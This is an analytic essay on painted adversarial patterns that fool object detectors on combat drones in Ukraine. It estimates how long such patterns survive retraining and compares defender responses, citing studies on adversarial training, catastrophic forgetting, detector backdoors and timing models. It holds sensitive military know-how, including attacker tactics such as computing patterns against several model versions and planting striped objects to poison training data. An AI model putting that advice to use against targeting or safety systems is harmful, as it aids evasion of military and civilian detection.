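Retraining a detector on one patch doesn't stop an attacker from computing another that works. In Bayer and colleagues' experiment, new patches still worked in every round. The detector's accuracy score was 0.52 when plain grey squares partly covered the people. In the version with one patch per round, the computed patches lowered the score by another 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most, across the original and retrained detectors. Later detectors did somewhat better on average, but none of the training schemes fully restored performance. Computing each patch took about three and a half hours on one high-end gaming graphics card.

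Defenders can do better by training against whole classes of attack. Adversarial training generates new attacks while the model is learning and trains it to resist them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained a detector against strong local patches combined with faint changes across the entire image. They then tested it against new patterns that covered a person's clothing. It scored 60 and 56 out of 100 against two such attacks, a large improvement on earlier defences, but the attacks still sometimes worked.

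That result matters for trucks because training on patches alone gave poor protection against patterns that covered the whole person. When the team doubled the size of the training patches, training went badly and the model became less robust, perhaps because the patches hid too much of the person. Training a model on roof patches may therefore not protect it against a full paint scheme.

In the malware study, adversarial training protected the model only against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training attacks had. When attackers changed more, their success rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. Training against larger changes also lowered the model's accuracy on normal files, from 99 per cent to 97 when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90 when they changed 15.

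Hardening a model can help the attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transfer much better than attacks computed on ordinary ones. Bayer and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested their patches on 21 other YOLO detectors. When the original detector was retrained only on the newest patches, the patches that beat it after its first retraining did more damage to the other detectors than the original patches had. A hardened model recovered from a crashed drone could therefore be a good surrogate for developing attacks on other models.

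An update can also introduce new weaknesses. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model which resists more attacks overall may still fail on some images for which no attack had worked against its predecessor. The study tested image classifiers against faint digital changes, so the size of the effect for painted vehicles is unknown. Still, the finding gives attackers a reason to keep patterns that have failed and try them again after the next update.

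Most of these fresh attacks require the retrained model's weights, which the attacker might get from a recovered drone. Without the weights, the attacker has to rely on transfer again, now to a model trained to resist similar patterns. A fresh pattern will therefore probably work less well in the field than in these experiments, and the attacker may need several tries.

### A range for the survival rate

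No published experiment appears to have tested the same pattern on a military vehicle before and after a routine update of a military detector, so the evidence doesn't support any particular value of s for the drones in Ukraine. The civilian experiments give a rough idea of what is possible when the defender doesn't know about the attack.

| Change to the model | Type of attack | Share of the original effect kept |
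|---|---|---|
| A few more passes of training | Faint changes to small images | More than 0.93 |
| New starting weights | Digital changes to small images | 0.97 |
| New starting weights | Ten changed bytes in a file | About 0.39 |
| YOLO11 to YOLO12 or YOLO26 | Largest on-screen patches | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| YOLO11 to YOLO12 or YOLO26 | Smallest on-screen patches | 0.37 to 0.81 |

These results run from just under 0.4 to 0.97. A rough working range for s is 0.4 to 0.9. The top is below the best results because all of these attacks were fed to the model digitally, so distance, dust and light did not weaken them. The range applies to a computed pattern if the developers stay within one family of detectors and have no labelled pictures of the pattern. The upper end suits a large pattern computed against several surrogates and used against a model that is updated in small steps. The lower end suits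 a small or barely effective pattern, or a model retrained from scratch. If the developers switch to a different type of detector, s could be well below 0.4, as the 4 to 30 per cent success rates against Faster R-CNN suggest.

Most of the numbers in the table are averages rather than probabilities. A value of 0.9 could mean that every patch lost a tenth of its effect or that one patch in ten stopped working completely. Outdoors, where a pattern often barely works to begin with, weakening may be as serious as failure. In sunlight, Woo and Lee's roof patches left the detector with more than half its normal confidence, so losing a fifth of their effect might leave the car plainly visible to the detector.

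The range of survival rates is too wide to settle whether patterns stop working before they reach the field. If each update were an independent test, a pattern with a 40 per cent chance of surviving one update would have a 6 per cent chance of surviving three, and a pattern with a 90 per cent chance would have a 73 per cent chance.

Either army could run its own tests to get a narrower estimate of how often an attack survives retraining. An attacker can retrain a surrogate for the drone's model ten times, with new starting weights and some new pictures, and count how many versions a pattern painted on a truck still fools. If it fools seven, the true rate for models of that kind could still be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, so a more precise estimate would need more versions. The result also depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the real model. The defender can test the real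 model directly, because a company that has kept its old versions can photograph a painted truck, run the pictures through each one and see which updates changed the result.

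## How a defender can answer a new pattern, and what each answer costs

Once a drone maker knows that its software is missing trucks with a new paint scheme, it has at least five ways to respond.

| Response | What speaks for it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the pattern | Restores detection of trucks already on the road | Misses return after a change of paint |
| Train on many generated patterns | May work on patterns nobody has seen yet | A new kind of pattern gets through, or the model finds fewer plain trucks |
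| Switch to a spare model | Needs no new pictures or training | The spare misses the same trucks in recorded video |
| Add another sensor | Paint may not affect it | Both sensors miss the truck, or the software trusts the wrong one |
| Let a person choose the target | A person can usually see the truck | Operators can't keep up, or drones lose their link before anyone picks a target |

### Retraining on the pattern

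The most direct response is to add pictures of the pattern to the training set. This requires no change to the drone's hardware or the crew's habits, and it worked almost completely for the radar detector that Zhang and colleagues retrained. But the attacker can then compute a different pattern.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, measured how much protection remains when that happens. They trained a detector on pictures containing 50 computed patches and an equal number of clean ones. The share of patched objects it missed fell from 62 per cent to 16 per cent. When they computed new patches against the retrained detector, it missed 59 per cent of the objects carrying them.

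The 16 per cent figure looks too good, because the same detector missed about 39 per cent of objects in ordinary pictures without patches. The test pictures may have overlapped with the training pictures. The 59 per cent figure is bad for the defender whether or not they did, although the team had the retrained model's weights when it computed the new patches.

### What repeated retraining can break

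A network can lose old abilities when engineers train it only on new pictures, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag measured this in software that detects drones in thermal video (*Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, 2026). The software's score on the first set of videos fell from 0.67 to 0.07 after they trained it on two more sets, the last without any protection against forgetting.

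That was an extreme change, because the last set showed almost only tiny, distant drones. The detector lost its ability to find large ones during the first pass through the new data. It never learned to find the tiny ones well either, with a best score of 0.08. Retraining on one paint scheme would change much less, since the target would still be a truck. But a similar fault could appear if all the footage of the new scheme were filmed by drones flying at one height.

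The weights had hardly moved during the damaging step. They scored 0.987 on a scale where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction as before. So engineers can't assume that a small update is safe.

Mixing old pictures into the new training helped a lot. Nguyen and colleagues kept 300 pictures from the first set, spread evenly over four target sizes, and showed the detector one of them for every four new ones. The detector then scored 0.36 or 0.45 on the first set, depending on how they had picked the pictures within each size. Each score comes from a single run.

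Training on a handful of pictures is especially risky. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), ordinary retraining on five pictures of each new class lowered a model's performance on the classes it already knew by 47 to 51 points. Better methods reduce the loss. *YOLO-IOD* (2025) reports that a detector which learned new classes in stages scored 5 to 9 per cent lower than one trained on everything at once, while an older method scored up to 41 per cent lower. Ukrainian companies mostly use small models, so they can probably retrain on all their old and new pictures each time, which avoids most of the problem but takes a few extra hours of computing.

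**False alarms.** Retraining can also make a detector report targets that aren't there. In the test by Lee and colleagues, the share of detections that were correct fell from 74.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the detector found slightly more of the real objects. A rough calculation from these figures gives about a fifth more false alarms on the same pictures.

Bayer and colleagues explain that if too many of the objects in the training pictures carry a patch, the detector learns to treat the patch as part of the object. A truck detector trained on too many striped trucks might start to flag striped barriers, or civilian lorries with striped tarpaulins. Bayer's team put patches on only a quarter of the people in their pictures, and the detector's score on people without patches fell only from 0.59 to 0.58.

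Even a small rise in such errors matters on a road with mostly civilian traffic. If there were 20 civilian vehicles for every military truck, and the software flagged 70 per cent of the trucks and 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles, about 22 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. If the error rate on civilian vehicles rose to 2 per cent, that share would rise to about 36 per cent. These rates are assumptions, since no Ukrainian developer appears to have published real ones. The extra errors would take up the time of an operator who checks each flag, but they could kill people if a drone strikes without an operator.

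**Errors that a quick test misses.** A company in a hurry will test the retrained model on trucks with the new paint and on ordinary trucks. That test can miss losses on other objects. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) took detectors that could find many kinds of object and retrained them on narrow collections of 247 labelled pictures. Accuracy on the narrow task rose, but the share of other objects that the detectors could still box accurately fell by 5 to 63 percentage points. The narrow test set contained none of those objects, so it couldn't reveal the loss. Among five otherwise identical runs on one collection, the detector that was most accurate on the narrow task had lost the most.

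A drone that hunts only trucks may not need to notice anything else. The loss matters more for reconnaissance software that is supposed to draw a person's attention to unfamiliar equipment. One extra round of testing is enough to detect it. Bui and colleagues also offer a simple repair: blend a quarter of the old model back into the new one. This recovered some of the lost coverage in every case they tried and lowered accuracy on the narrow task by at most 2.5 points. But the pattern fooled the old model, so blending it back in could make the new one vulnerable again. Bui and colleagues had no reason to test for this, so a drone maker would need to test the blended model against the painted trucks.

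A test can also be too small to reveal the damage a change does to a model. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding*, an AI coding agent edited a model instead of retraining it, and used a quick check to see whether performance on the old classes had dropped. The check never showed a loss of more than 0.56 points in 336 runs. On the full test, the worst run had lost 5.5 points, partly because the model now confused zebras and sheep with the new classes.

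### Objects planted for the camera

A defender who collects training pictures quickly has less time to check whether the enemy placed an object for a drone to film. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train on footage from their own battlefield operations and on pictures from social media. Russian forces can influence both sources, because they choose what to put on their own roads and their soldiers post many of the social media pictures.

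Russian forces could exploit retraining by putting the new stripes on wrecks, sheds and abandoned cars. If hurried annotators labelled everything with stripes as a truck, the retrained model would produce more false alarms. Russian forces could also paint a conspicuous mark on nearly every truck for a few months, wait for the model to learn it, and then remove it. Even with correct labels, a model that had come to rely on the mark might miss trucks without it. Keeping plenty of older pictures of unmarked trucks in the training set would protect against this.

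A more ambitious attacker could try to plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Mirage* (2026) describes one for detectors that use lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The attacker attaches a patch to some objects and gets a few scans of them into the training data with correct labels, so checking the labels wouldn't expose the attack. Later, the same patch on another object makes the detector misclassify it.

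It is doubtful that this would work from a roadside. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that existing attacks of this kind on object detectors sometimes failed even with far more poisoned pictures. It also cites earlier work in which triggers learned from digitally edited pictures worked less well as physical objects. Russian forces also couldn't know which footage a company would use. But the defender can't count on catching a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested several existing checks and found that none worked well against backdoors that disrupt the detection of everything in a scene.

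There seems to be no public record of either army planting objects to corrupt the other's training data. Striped junk that wastes annotators' time is a more realistic worry than a backdoor. A company can limit the damage by capping how many pictures it takes from any one road or social media account, and by testing each new model on older footage it trusts. The cap slows collection, which may already take up to two weeks.

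### Training for general robustness

Developers can try to train a model that resists patterns in general, rather than waiting for each new one. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) did this in *ARMOR* for software that finds cars in pictures taken from above, using only 780 training pictures. They first trained the detector normally. They then trained it on pictures with everything except the cars blacked out and a patch of random coloured pixels on each car, so that it had to rely on the rest of the car. Finally, they added the original pictures back.

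They then measured the detector's average confidence that a car was present. A car usually counts as detected if confidence is above 0.50.

| Test | Ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, digital patch computed on the original model | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, digital patch computed on the defended model | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, printed patch on a real car | 0.38 | 0.75 |
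| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The method does little harm on sharp pictures and helps a lot when there is a patch. But on blurred pictures of moving cars without a patch, confidence was almost a third lower than with ordinary retraining. That is a serious drawback for a drone that attacks moving trucks. The test used three palm-sized cars with pull-back motors, so the loss on real vehicles could be larger or smaller.

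Without the last stage of training, the detector produced so many false alarms that its accuracy score on unpatched pictures fell from 1.00 to 0.64. Wang and colleagues also tried standard adversarial training and found that, with so few pictures, it was unstable and performed poorly in every test.

Random patches also take almost no time to make, whereas Lee and colleagues needed 113 hours on one graphics card to compute 25 patches with a method they had designed to be fast. Their older method took 49 hours for a single patch.

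General training can still fail on a new kind of pattern. The random patches in *ARMOR* covered only the middle of each car, and the team didn't test paint over a whole vehicle. Zheng and colleagues studied why natural-looking patches got past most of the defences they tested. These patches had about as much fine detail as the others, although researchers had often assumed that unusually fine detail makes adversarial patches detectable. Zheng's team concluded that the natural-looking patches were hard to defend against because they resembled ordinary picture content. A pattern based on normal army camouflage might get past a defence for the same reason.

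For stripes and other improvised paint, developers could try a simpler version by digitally repainting the trucks in their existing pictures with random stripes, blotches and colours before any such truck appears. No published test shows how well this would work on real trucks, but trying it would take little effort because the pictures are already labelled.

The choice between the two approaches depends mostly on how fast the attacker can renew patterns. If the Russians need three months to repaint a fleet and the Ukrainians need three weeks to retrain, answering each pattern separately is good enough and avoids losing accuracy on moving vehicles. If the Russians can change patterns as fast as the Ukrainians retrain, the Ukrainians will always be behind, and each hurried update brings another chance of forgetting or false alarms. General training is then worth some lost accuracy. A company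 can also use both approaches by sending out a quick fix for the pattern it has seen and including the general training in its next routine update, once it has tested the result on moving trucks.

### Holding a spare model back

Zhang and colleagues also tested their proposal to switch models once the enemy has stolen the weights. The defender splits the training pictures into several parts, trains a separate model on each, deploys one and keeps the others as spares, so it doesn't need to retrain after an attack.

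Splitting the training pictures leaves each model with fewer to learn from. A single model trained on all the pictures labelled 18 per cent of images correctly under a black-box attack. When the team split the pictures three ways, the models scored only 10 to 12 per cent under the same attack. That is hardly better than the 8 per cent the full model scored under a white-box attack, in which the attacker had its weights. The team judged the defence "generally more harmful than protective" unless the defender has unlimited data, and thought it might be advisable only when a white-box attack is very likely. It did not report how accurate the smaller models were on normal images, where any loss of accuracy would affect the defender every day.

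The test used a small public set of images. Ukraine has millions of labelled frames, so splitting them might do less harm. A company could also avoid splitting its data by training every spare on all its images and varying only the starting weights or the design, but the spares would then share more weaknesses with the deployed model.

A spare's main advantage is speed, because it is ready before the attack. By the earlier estimates, not having to collect, label and train on new pictures would cut the defender's response time from 13 days to seven in the fast case and from 140 to 105 in the slow one. The company should first run the spare on recorded video of the painted trucks. If the pattern is improvised paint that appears in none of the training pictures, the spare will probably miss it too.

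Zhang and colleagues considered two related defences that change the model's input. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way made attacks much less effective, but cut the model's accuracy on normal images by 20 per cent. They also recommended examining each picture at several sizes, with a model suited to each, because a patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. A cheap drone chip would have trouble running several models at once, so this second defence is better suited to reconnaissance software on the ground.

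### Adding another sensor

Zhang and colleagues saw more promise in combining sensors. Their scenario used a camera, radar and intercepted radio signals, and they argued that a printed patch meant to fool the camera would not fool the other two. An attempt to fool one sensor can also help another. A metal reflector, for example, may hide a truck from radar software but make a bright spot that could prompt someone to send a camera.

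The team drew its evidence about combining sensors from a March 2018 accident and didn't measure how well a combined system resists attack. In the accident, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. The team concluded that software should keep a continuous record of each object and match new detections to it, whatever the object's latest label.

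More recent tests support the warning. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers five designs that combine a camera with radar. Moderate disturbances to the camera picture caused severe errors, even though the radar was working normally. The paper recommends that software check whether the sensors agree and rely less on one that seems to have gone wrong.

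A small drone's second sensor would probably be a thermal camera. A truck's engine stays hot under any paint, but thermal cameras can be fooled too. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) describes a board of light bulbs, costing about $5, that cut a thermal detector's score on pedestrians by 34.5 per cent. It also warns that if software relies on the thermal camera whenever the ordinary picture is dark, a thermal trick can decide the result.

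An attacker can target both cameras at once. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing that hid people from detectors using both visible and thermal images. The clothing had a separate material for each camera, placed side by side so that neither covered the other. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, stresses that this is much harder than printing a pattern, because one object has to look right to two sensors that rely on different physics. Doing it on a truck would be harder still, since the engine and exhaust heat up as it drives.

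A thermal camera makes the attacker's job much harder, but not impossible. The defender has to pay for a thermal camera on every drone and train another model. Using both cameras could also help the defender notice a new pattern sooner. If the thermal detector repeatedly finds trucks where the daylight detector finds none, the software can save those clips for a person to review.

### Letting a person choose the target

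The fastest response is to stop relying on the software to find trucks. A crew can do this on the day it learns of the pattern, without waiting for the drone maker. Crews can keep using terminal guidance, which steers the drone over the last stretch. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Crews then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

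The army can no longer search without constant human attention. Each operator can watch only a few feeds and gets tired. Ordinary camouflage and decoys can also fool people in cases where they may not fool software. Operators have to check the whole image, including the parts where the software has flagged nothing.

This response doesn't help a drone that loses its link before anyone has picked a target. Until an update arrives, a unit can use drones that might lose their link only on roads where the new paint hasn't appeared, and keep fibre-optic drones or drones with a reliable radio link for the roads where it has.

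## Estimating how long an attack will work and when to use it

Before an army pays for a pattern, it can estimate the chance that the pattern will still work when a drone first encounters a painted truck, and the fraction of the time after that when the pattern will protect the trucks. The inputs below are illustrative. The evidence gives only wide ranges for most of them, so an analyst with better numbers should use those instead.

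### The chance that a pattern works on its first day

Let L be the number of days between the date of the model the attacker worked from and the first use of the pattern. If the defender retrains every U days, the model goes through L/U updates in that time. If the pattern has the same chance, s, of surviving each update, then:

Chance of working at first use = s^(L/U)

With eight weeks of preparation (L = 56) and an update every two weeks (U = 14), the pattern has to survive four updates. Its chance of doing so is 0.41 if s is 0.8, but only 0.0016 if s is 0.2. The table gives the chance for other update intervals with the same preparation time.

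| Update interval (U) | s = 0.9 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.0007 | Almost 0 |
| 14 days | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
| 28 days | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 56 days | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

How long an attack will work depends on s as well as the update interval. A pattern has about the same chance of surviving weekly updates with s at 0.9 as updates every eight weeks with s at 0.4. The retraining experiments suggested a working range of 0.4 to 0.9 for s. The lowest value in the table would suit a defender who switches to a different type of detector.

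L can be longer than the attacker thinks. If soldiers recover a drone in March and its model dates from January, two months of updates may already have happened. But the attacker can shorten L by having the vinyl and painters ready before computing the pattern, since that step takes only hours. Cutting L from 56 days to 28 would raise the chance that the attack works from 0.41 to 0.64 when s is 0.8.

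The formula also assumes that surviving one update doesn't change a pattern's chance of surviving the next. Suppose half of an attacker's patterns exploit a weakness that every version of the model shares, so they always survive, and the rest have a 0.6 chance of surviving each update. The average chance of surviving the first update is 0.8, from which the formula predicts that 41 per cent of the patterns would survive four updates, but 56 per cent would. The formula can instead overestimate survival when patterns weaken gradually, because a pattern that loses a tenth of its effect at each update might survive three and then fail at the fourth.

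### The share of time with cover

Once the trucks are painted, the pattern works for D days, the defender's response time. The trucks then go without cover for R days, the attacker's renewal time. Over many such cycles:

Share of time with a working attack = D/(D + R)

| Case | D (days) | R (days) | Share of time with cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21 | 14 | 60% |
| Both sides twice as fast | 10.5 | 7 | 60% |
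| Only the defender faster | 7 | 14 | 33% |
| Only the attacker faster, with replacements ready | 21 | 2 | 91% |
| Fast defender, replacements ready | 7 | 2 | 78% |

If both sides double their speed, neither gains any time. But the attacker has more work, because it now needs about 21 patterns a year instead of ten and has to put each one on the trucks.

Under the earlier estimates of 13 to 140 days for D and 15 to 164 days for R, the trucks could have cover anywhere from 7 to 90 per cent of the time. Cover would be lowest with the fastest defender and the slowest attacker in those ranges, and highest with the reverse. If both sides are at the fast end, or both at the slow end, the trucks have cover 46 per cent of the time.

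The two-day renewal in the table is optimistic. Renewal took about six days in the earlier fast case with stored covers, which gives a share of 78 per cent. If the owners take 90 days to notice that the pattern has failed, the share falls to 19 per cent.

If an army instead changes covers every 21 days and each new pattern works, its trucks are protected almost all the time if D really is 21 days, but only 62 per cent of the time if D is 13 days.

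Routine retraining lowers all these shares because it can break a pattern before the targeted fix arrives. With an update every 14 days and D at 21, a pattern would last about 18 days on average if s is 0.8 and about 12 if s is 0.4. A replacement can also fail before it reaches the trucks. If each replacement must survive one update, and the army needs another 14 days whenever one fails, the 60 per cent share at the starting point falls to about 50 per cent if s is 0.8 and 26 per cent if s is 0.4.

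### Drones that keep the old model

The calculation so far assumes that all the drones change models on the same day. Suppose instead that 30 per cent keep the old model and that the old pattern still fools them. At the starting point, the trucks' paint would fool every searching drone for 60 per cent of the time and 30 per cent of them for the rest, an average of 72 per cent.

That assumes each new pattern also fools the old model. If the attacker computes it only against the latest version and it fails on the old one, the average drops to 54 per cent. An attacker who knows that several versions are in use should therefore compute the pattern against all of them together.

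The drones with old software matter less on a road where a truck is likely to meet several drones. During the gap between working patterns, a truck has a 30 per cent chance of fooling one drone but less than a 3 per cent chance of fooling three out of three, and it can take only one drone finding the truck for it to be attacked.

Hackers face a similar situation when some owners are slow to patch their computers. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, income from old attacks shrinks exponentially as owners patch, and a new attack adds only the systems that the old ones didn't cover. An army with few painters likewise has a reason to wait before applying new paint. If a Ukrainian brigade draws drones at random from 45 days' supply, about 80 per cent of those it flies still have the old model ten days after the first updated delivery. New paint could then win back at most the other 20 per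 cent, compared with 70 per cent after 54 days.

### Using a pattern now or holding it back

An army with a working pattern can also save it for an important operation. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied this choice for cyber weapons, which depend on software flaws that the target may fix. They define a weapon's persistence, P, as the chance that it still works in the next period if it is not used, and its stealth, S, as the chance that it still works after it is used.

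The owner knows what is at stake today but only the odds of what will be at stake later. The best policy is to set a threshold and use the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. Let p be the chance that they do so in a given period, and G the average gain when they do. A discount factor, w, makes later gains count for less. The value of owning the weapon, V, is then:

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first part covers periods in which the owner uses the weapon, gains G and may still have it afterwards. The second covers periods of waiting. Solving for V gives:

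V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes from one to six. They set the discount factor, w, at 0.9 and assume that using the weapon halves its chance of lasting until the next roll. If persistence is 0.1, the owner should use the weapon on any roll, because it will probably be useless by the next one. If persistence is 1, the owner should wait for a four or higher. Greater stealth lowers the threshold, because a weapon that survives use can be used again. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold falls from three to one as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

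For a painted pattern, persistence is the chance that it survives routine retraining while in storage. Stealth is the chance that it survives routine retraining and also escapes a targeted fix. The next table applies the formula to four-week periods with two routine updates in each. A pattern is worth 1 in an ordinary period and 10 during a major offensive, which has a one-in-six chance of occurring in any period. A conspicuous pattern has a 10 per cent chance of escaping a targeted fix for four weeks, and a discreet one has a 90 per cent chance. The discount factor is again 0.9.

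| Pattern | s | Persistence | Stealth | Value if used at once | Value if kept for an offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 2.7 | **4.4** |
| Conspicuous | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.02 | **2.5** | 1.9 |
| Discreet | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | **7.3** | 5.9 |
| Discreet | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.14 | **2.9** | 1.9 |

Waiting is better only for the conspicuous pattern that keeps well in storage. For conspicuous patterns, the two policies are equally good when s is about 0.69, which is well inside the range of 0.4 to 0.9. An army therefore can't decide from the laboratory evidence whether to hold such a pattern back. Conspicuous improvised paint may be a better candidate for storage, since it doesn't depend on the model's exact weights.

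The choice also depends on how much the stakes vary. When the stakes are constant, Axelrod and Iliev find that the owner should use the weapon immediately and for as long as it works. The stakes are nearly constant for supply trucks, which drive the same dangerous roads every day, but not for vehicles assembled for a single large attack.

The two best illustrations of the model come from outside drone warfare. Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, relied on four unknown software flaws, so it was unlikely to remain usable for long if held back. It was also well hidden and went undetected for 17 months. The model favours using such a weapon quickly, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that its makers did. In September 2010 China, which had 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports, cut them off during a dispute with Japan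 over a detained trawler captain. Japan released him within three days, but it and other countries then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved that leverage for a time when more was at stake.

A painted pattern held in reserve will probably stop working much sooner than a typical cyber weapon. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of browser flaws over three years. A pattern with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each update (s = 0.9) would have about a 6 per cent chance of surviving a year of fortnightly updates.

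A critic on a University of Kent blog objected that users of the model must guess probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure, such as an attack's effect. The case studies don't remove that problem, because Axelrod and Iliev judged the stakes after the events. They explain Iran's hasty and quickly detected attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco by saying that the stakes must have seemed high, but that reasoning could explain almost any timing.

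The model also covers only one weapon. If an army can make another pattern with two weeks of work and some paint, it has much less reason to wait before using the first one, because doing so would not use up its only chance of surprise.

### The year-long delay over Window

British commanders faced this choice during the Second World War with Window, strips of metallised paper that bombers dropped to confuse German radar. Each strip was about half as long as the radar's wavelength, so it reflected the signal strongly, and 2,000 of them looked like a heavy bomber on radar. Tests had shown by early 1943 that Window would work very well, according to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, but the government feared that the Germans would copy it and blind British radar.

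In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), Jack Furner, a wartime navigator in Stirling bombers, describes a year of hesitation over using foil against radar. Fighter Command objected until it had evidence that its new radar could tell aircraft from foil. The History Learning Site dates the War Cabinet's consent to its use to 15 July 1943.

Bombers first dropped the strips over Hamburg on the night of 24–25 July. Searchlights waved aimlessly and the anti-aircraft fire was badly aimed. *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, from the RAF history on ibiblio, records the loss of 12 of the 791 bombers sent. At the 5 per cent loss rate that Furner gives for mid-1943, the RAF would have lost about 40.

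The low losses did not last. The figures for the Berlin raids come from the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, and the rest from Furner.

| Raid | Days since first use | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 24–25 July | 0 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27–28 July | 3 | About 2% |
| Hamburg, 29–30 July | 5 | 3–4% |
| Peenemünde, 17–18 August | 24 | About 7% |
| Berlin, 31 August | 38 | 7.6% |
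| Berlin, 3–4 September | 41 | 6.3% |

German pilots recovered mainly by relying less on radar. They flew freely over the target and looked for bombers silhouetted against the fires, instead of waiting for a ground controller to guide them to one bomber. A German radar operator said of a Berlin raid in late August that "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night". On 31 August other German aircraft dropped white flares from above to light up the bombers. Radar operators also learned to distinguish fast aircraft from slowly drifting foil.

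On these figures, the Germans needed three to six weeks to push bomber losses back above the old average. But Berlin was a longer and more dangerous trip than Hamburg, and 17 of the 47 aircraft lost on 31 August were Stirlings, which were especially vulnerable. Window still gave some protection, since bombers that strayed outside the cloud of foil suffered the most. The RAF dropped Window on every raid until the end of the war, in lengths that matched different radar frequencies.

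The delay in using Window is hard to judge with Axelrod and Iliev's model. Window was impossible to hide once in use, and it remained effective while held back because the Germans had invented the same thing without preparing a defence. Both facts favoured waiting. But Bomber Command was losing aircraft on almost every large raid, so the stakes were constantly high, which favoured early use.

The model has no separate term for the enemy copying the weapon, so an analyst would have to subtract the resulting harm from G. The harm was small in this case because Germany, which first used its own foil over Britain in October 1943, had too few bombers left to gain much from it. A truck pattern is also easy to copy, so an army should expect the enemy to adopt any pattern that works.

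### Partial effects, several patterns and failures nobody sees

The formula D/(D + R) treats an attack as either working or not, but Window went on helping after the Germans had adapted, and a pattern painted on a truck may have only a partial effect from the start. Suppose software normally detects 70 per cent of trucks, and a working pattern cuts that to 30 per cent. If the pattern works 60 per cent of the time, the software detects 46 per cent of the trucks overall. The pattern therefore prevents about a third of detections, although the formula counts the trucks as covered 60 per cent of the time.

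An army can also use several patterns at once. If it puts three on different trucks and each has a 60 per cent chance of working on a given day, an average of 60 per cent of the trucks are still protected. But the chance that no pattern works that day falls from 40 per cent to about 6 per cent, provided they fail independently. Each pattern would also appear in fewer pictures, which would slow retraining against it. However, a thermal camera could defeat all three at once.

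An unnoticed failure can distort these estimates more than either of those complications. In 1940 German bombers followed radio beams, known as X-Gerät, to their targets. British intelligence concluded that jamming the beams had worked, because the unit that led the raid on Coventry on 14–15 November never again led one that caused such concentrated destruction. When the historian Alfred Price asked the unit's radio operators about the jamming decades later, none remembered it.

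An officer from the unit told Price that it had switched on decoy beams first, for the British to jam, and had turned on the real ones only minutes before the bombers arrived. Price then found only four cases of effective jamming in the unit's raid reports. In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's journal, he attributes the destruction of Coventry to a full moon, a clear sky, weak defences and old timbered buildings.

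The owners of painted trucks could make the same mistake if their losses happened to drop during a foggy month, and R would keep growing. A jammer or a pattern can also help because of what the enemy believes about it. Jamming did not hide the signals of Knickebein, a simpler German beam system, but Price says it led crews to stop using the beams because they feared night fighters were waiting along them. A weak pattern might make drone crews distrust their software in the same way.

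### When each side anticipates the other

Both formulas treat the opponent's timing as fixed, but real opponents adjust their timing in response to each other. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game that allows for this, in which two players compete for one resource, such as a computer. Either can take control at any time but incurs a penalty for each move. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who had control only by moving. For painted trucks, the attacker's move would be a new pattern, and the defender's would be an update that defeats the current pattern.

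If an attacker and a defender each move at regular intervals without knowing the other's schedule, the slower one has control for a share of the time equal to the shorter interval divided by twice the longer one. An attacker who repaints every 28 days against a defender who updates every 14 therefore has control a quarter of the time. The attacker has a one-in-two chance of repainting in any 14-day period between updates, and the new pattern then works for half of that period on average.

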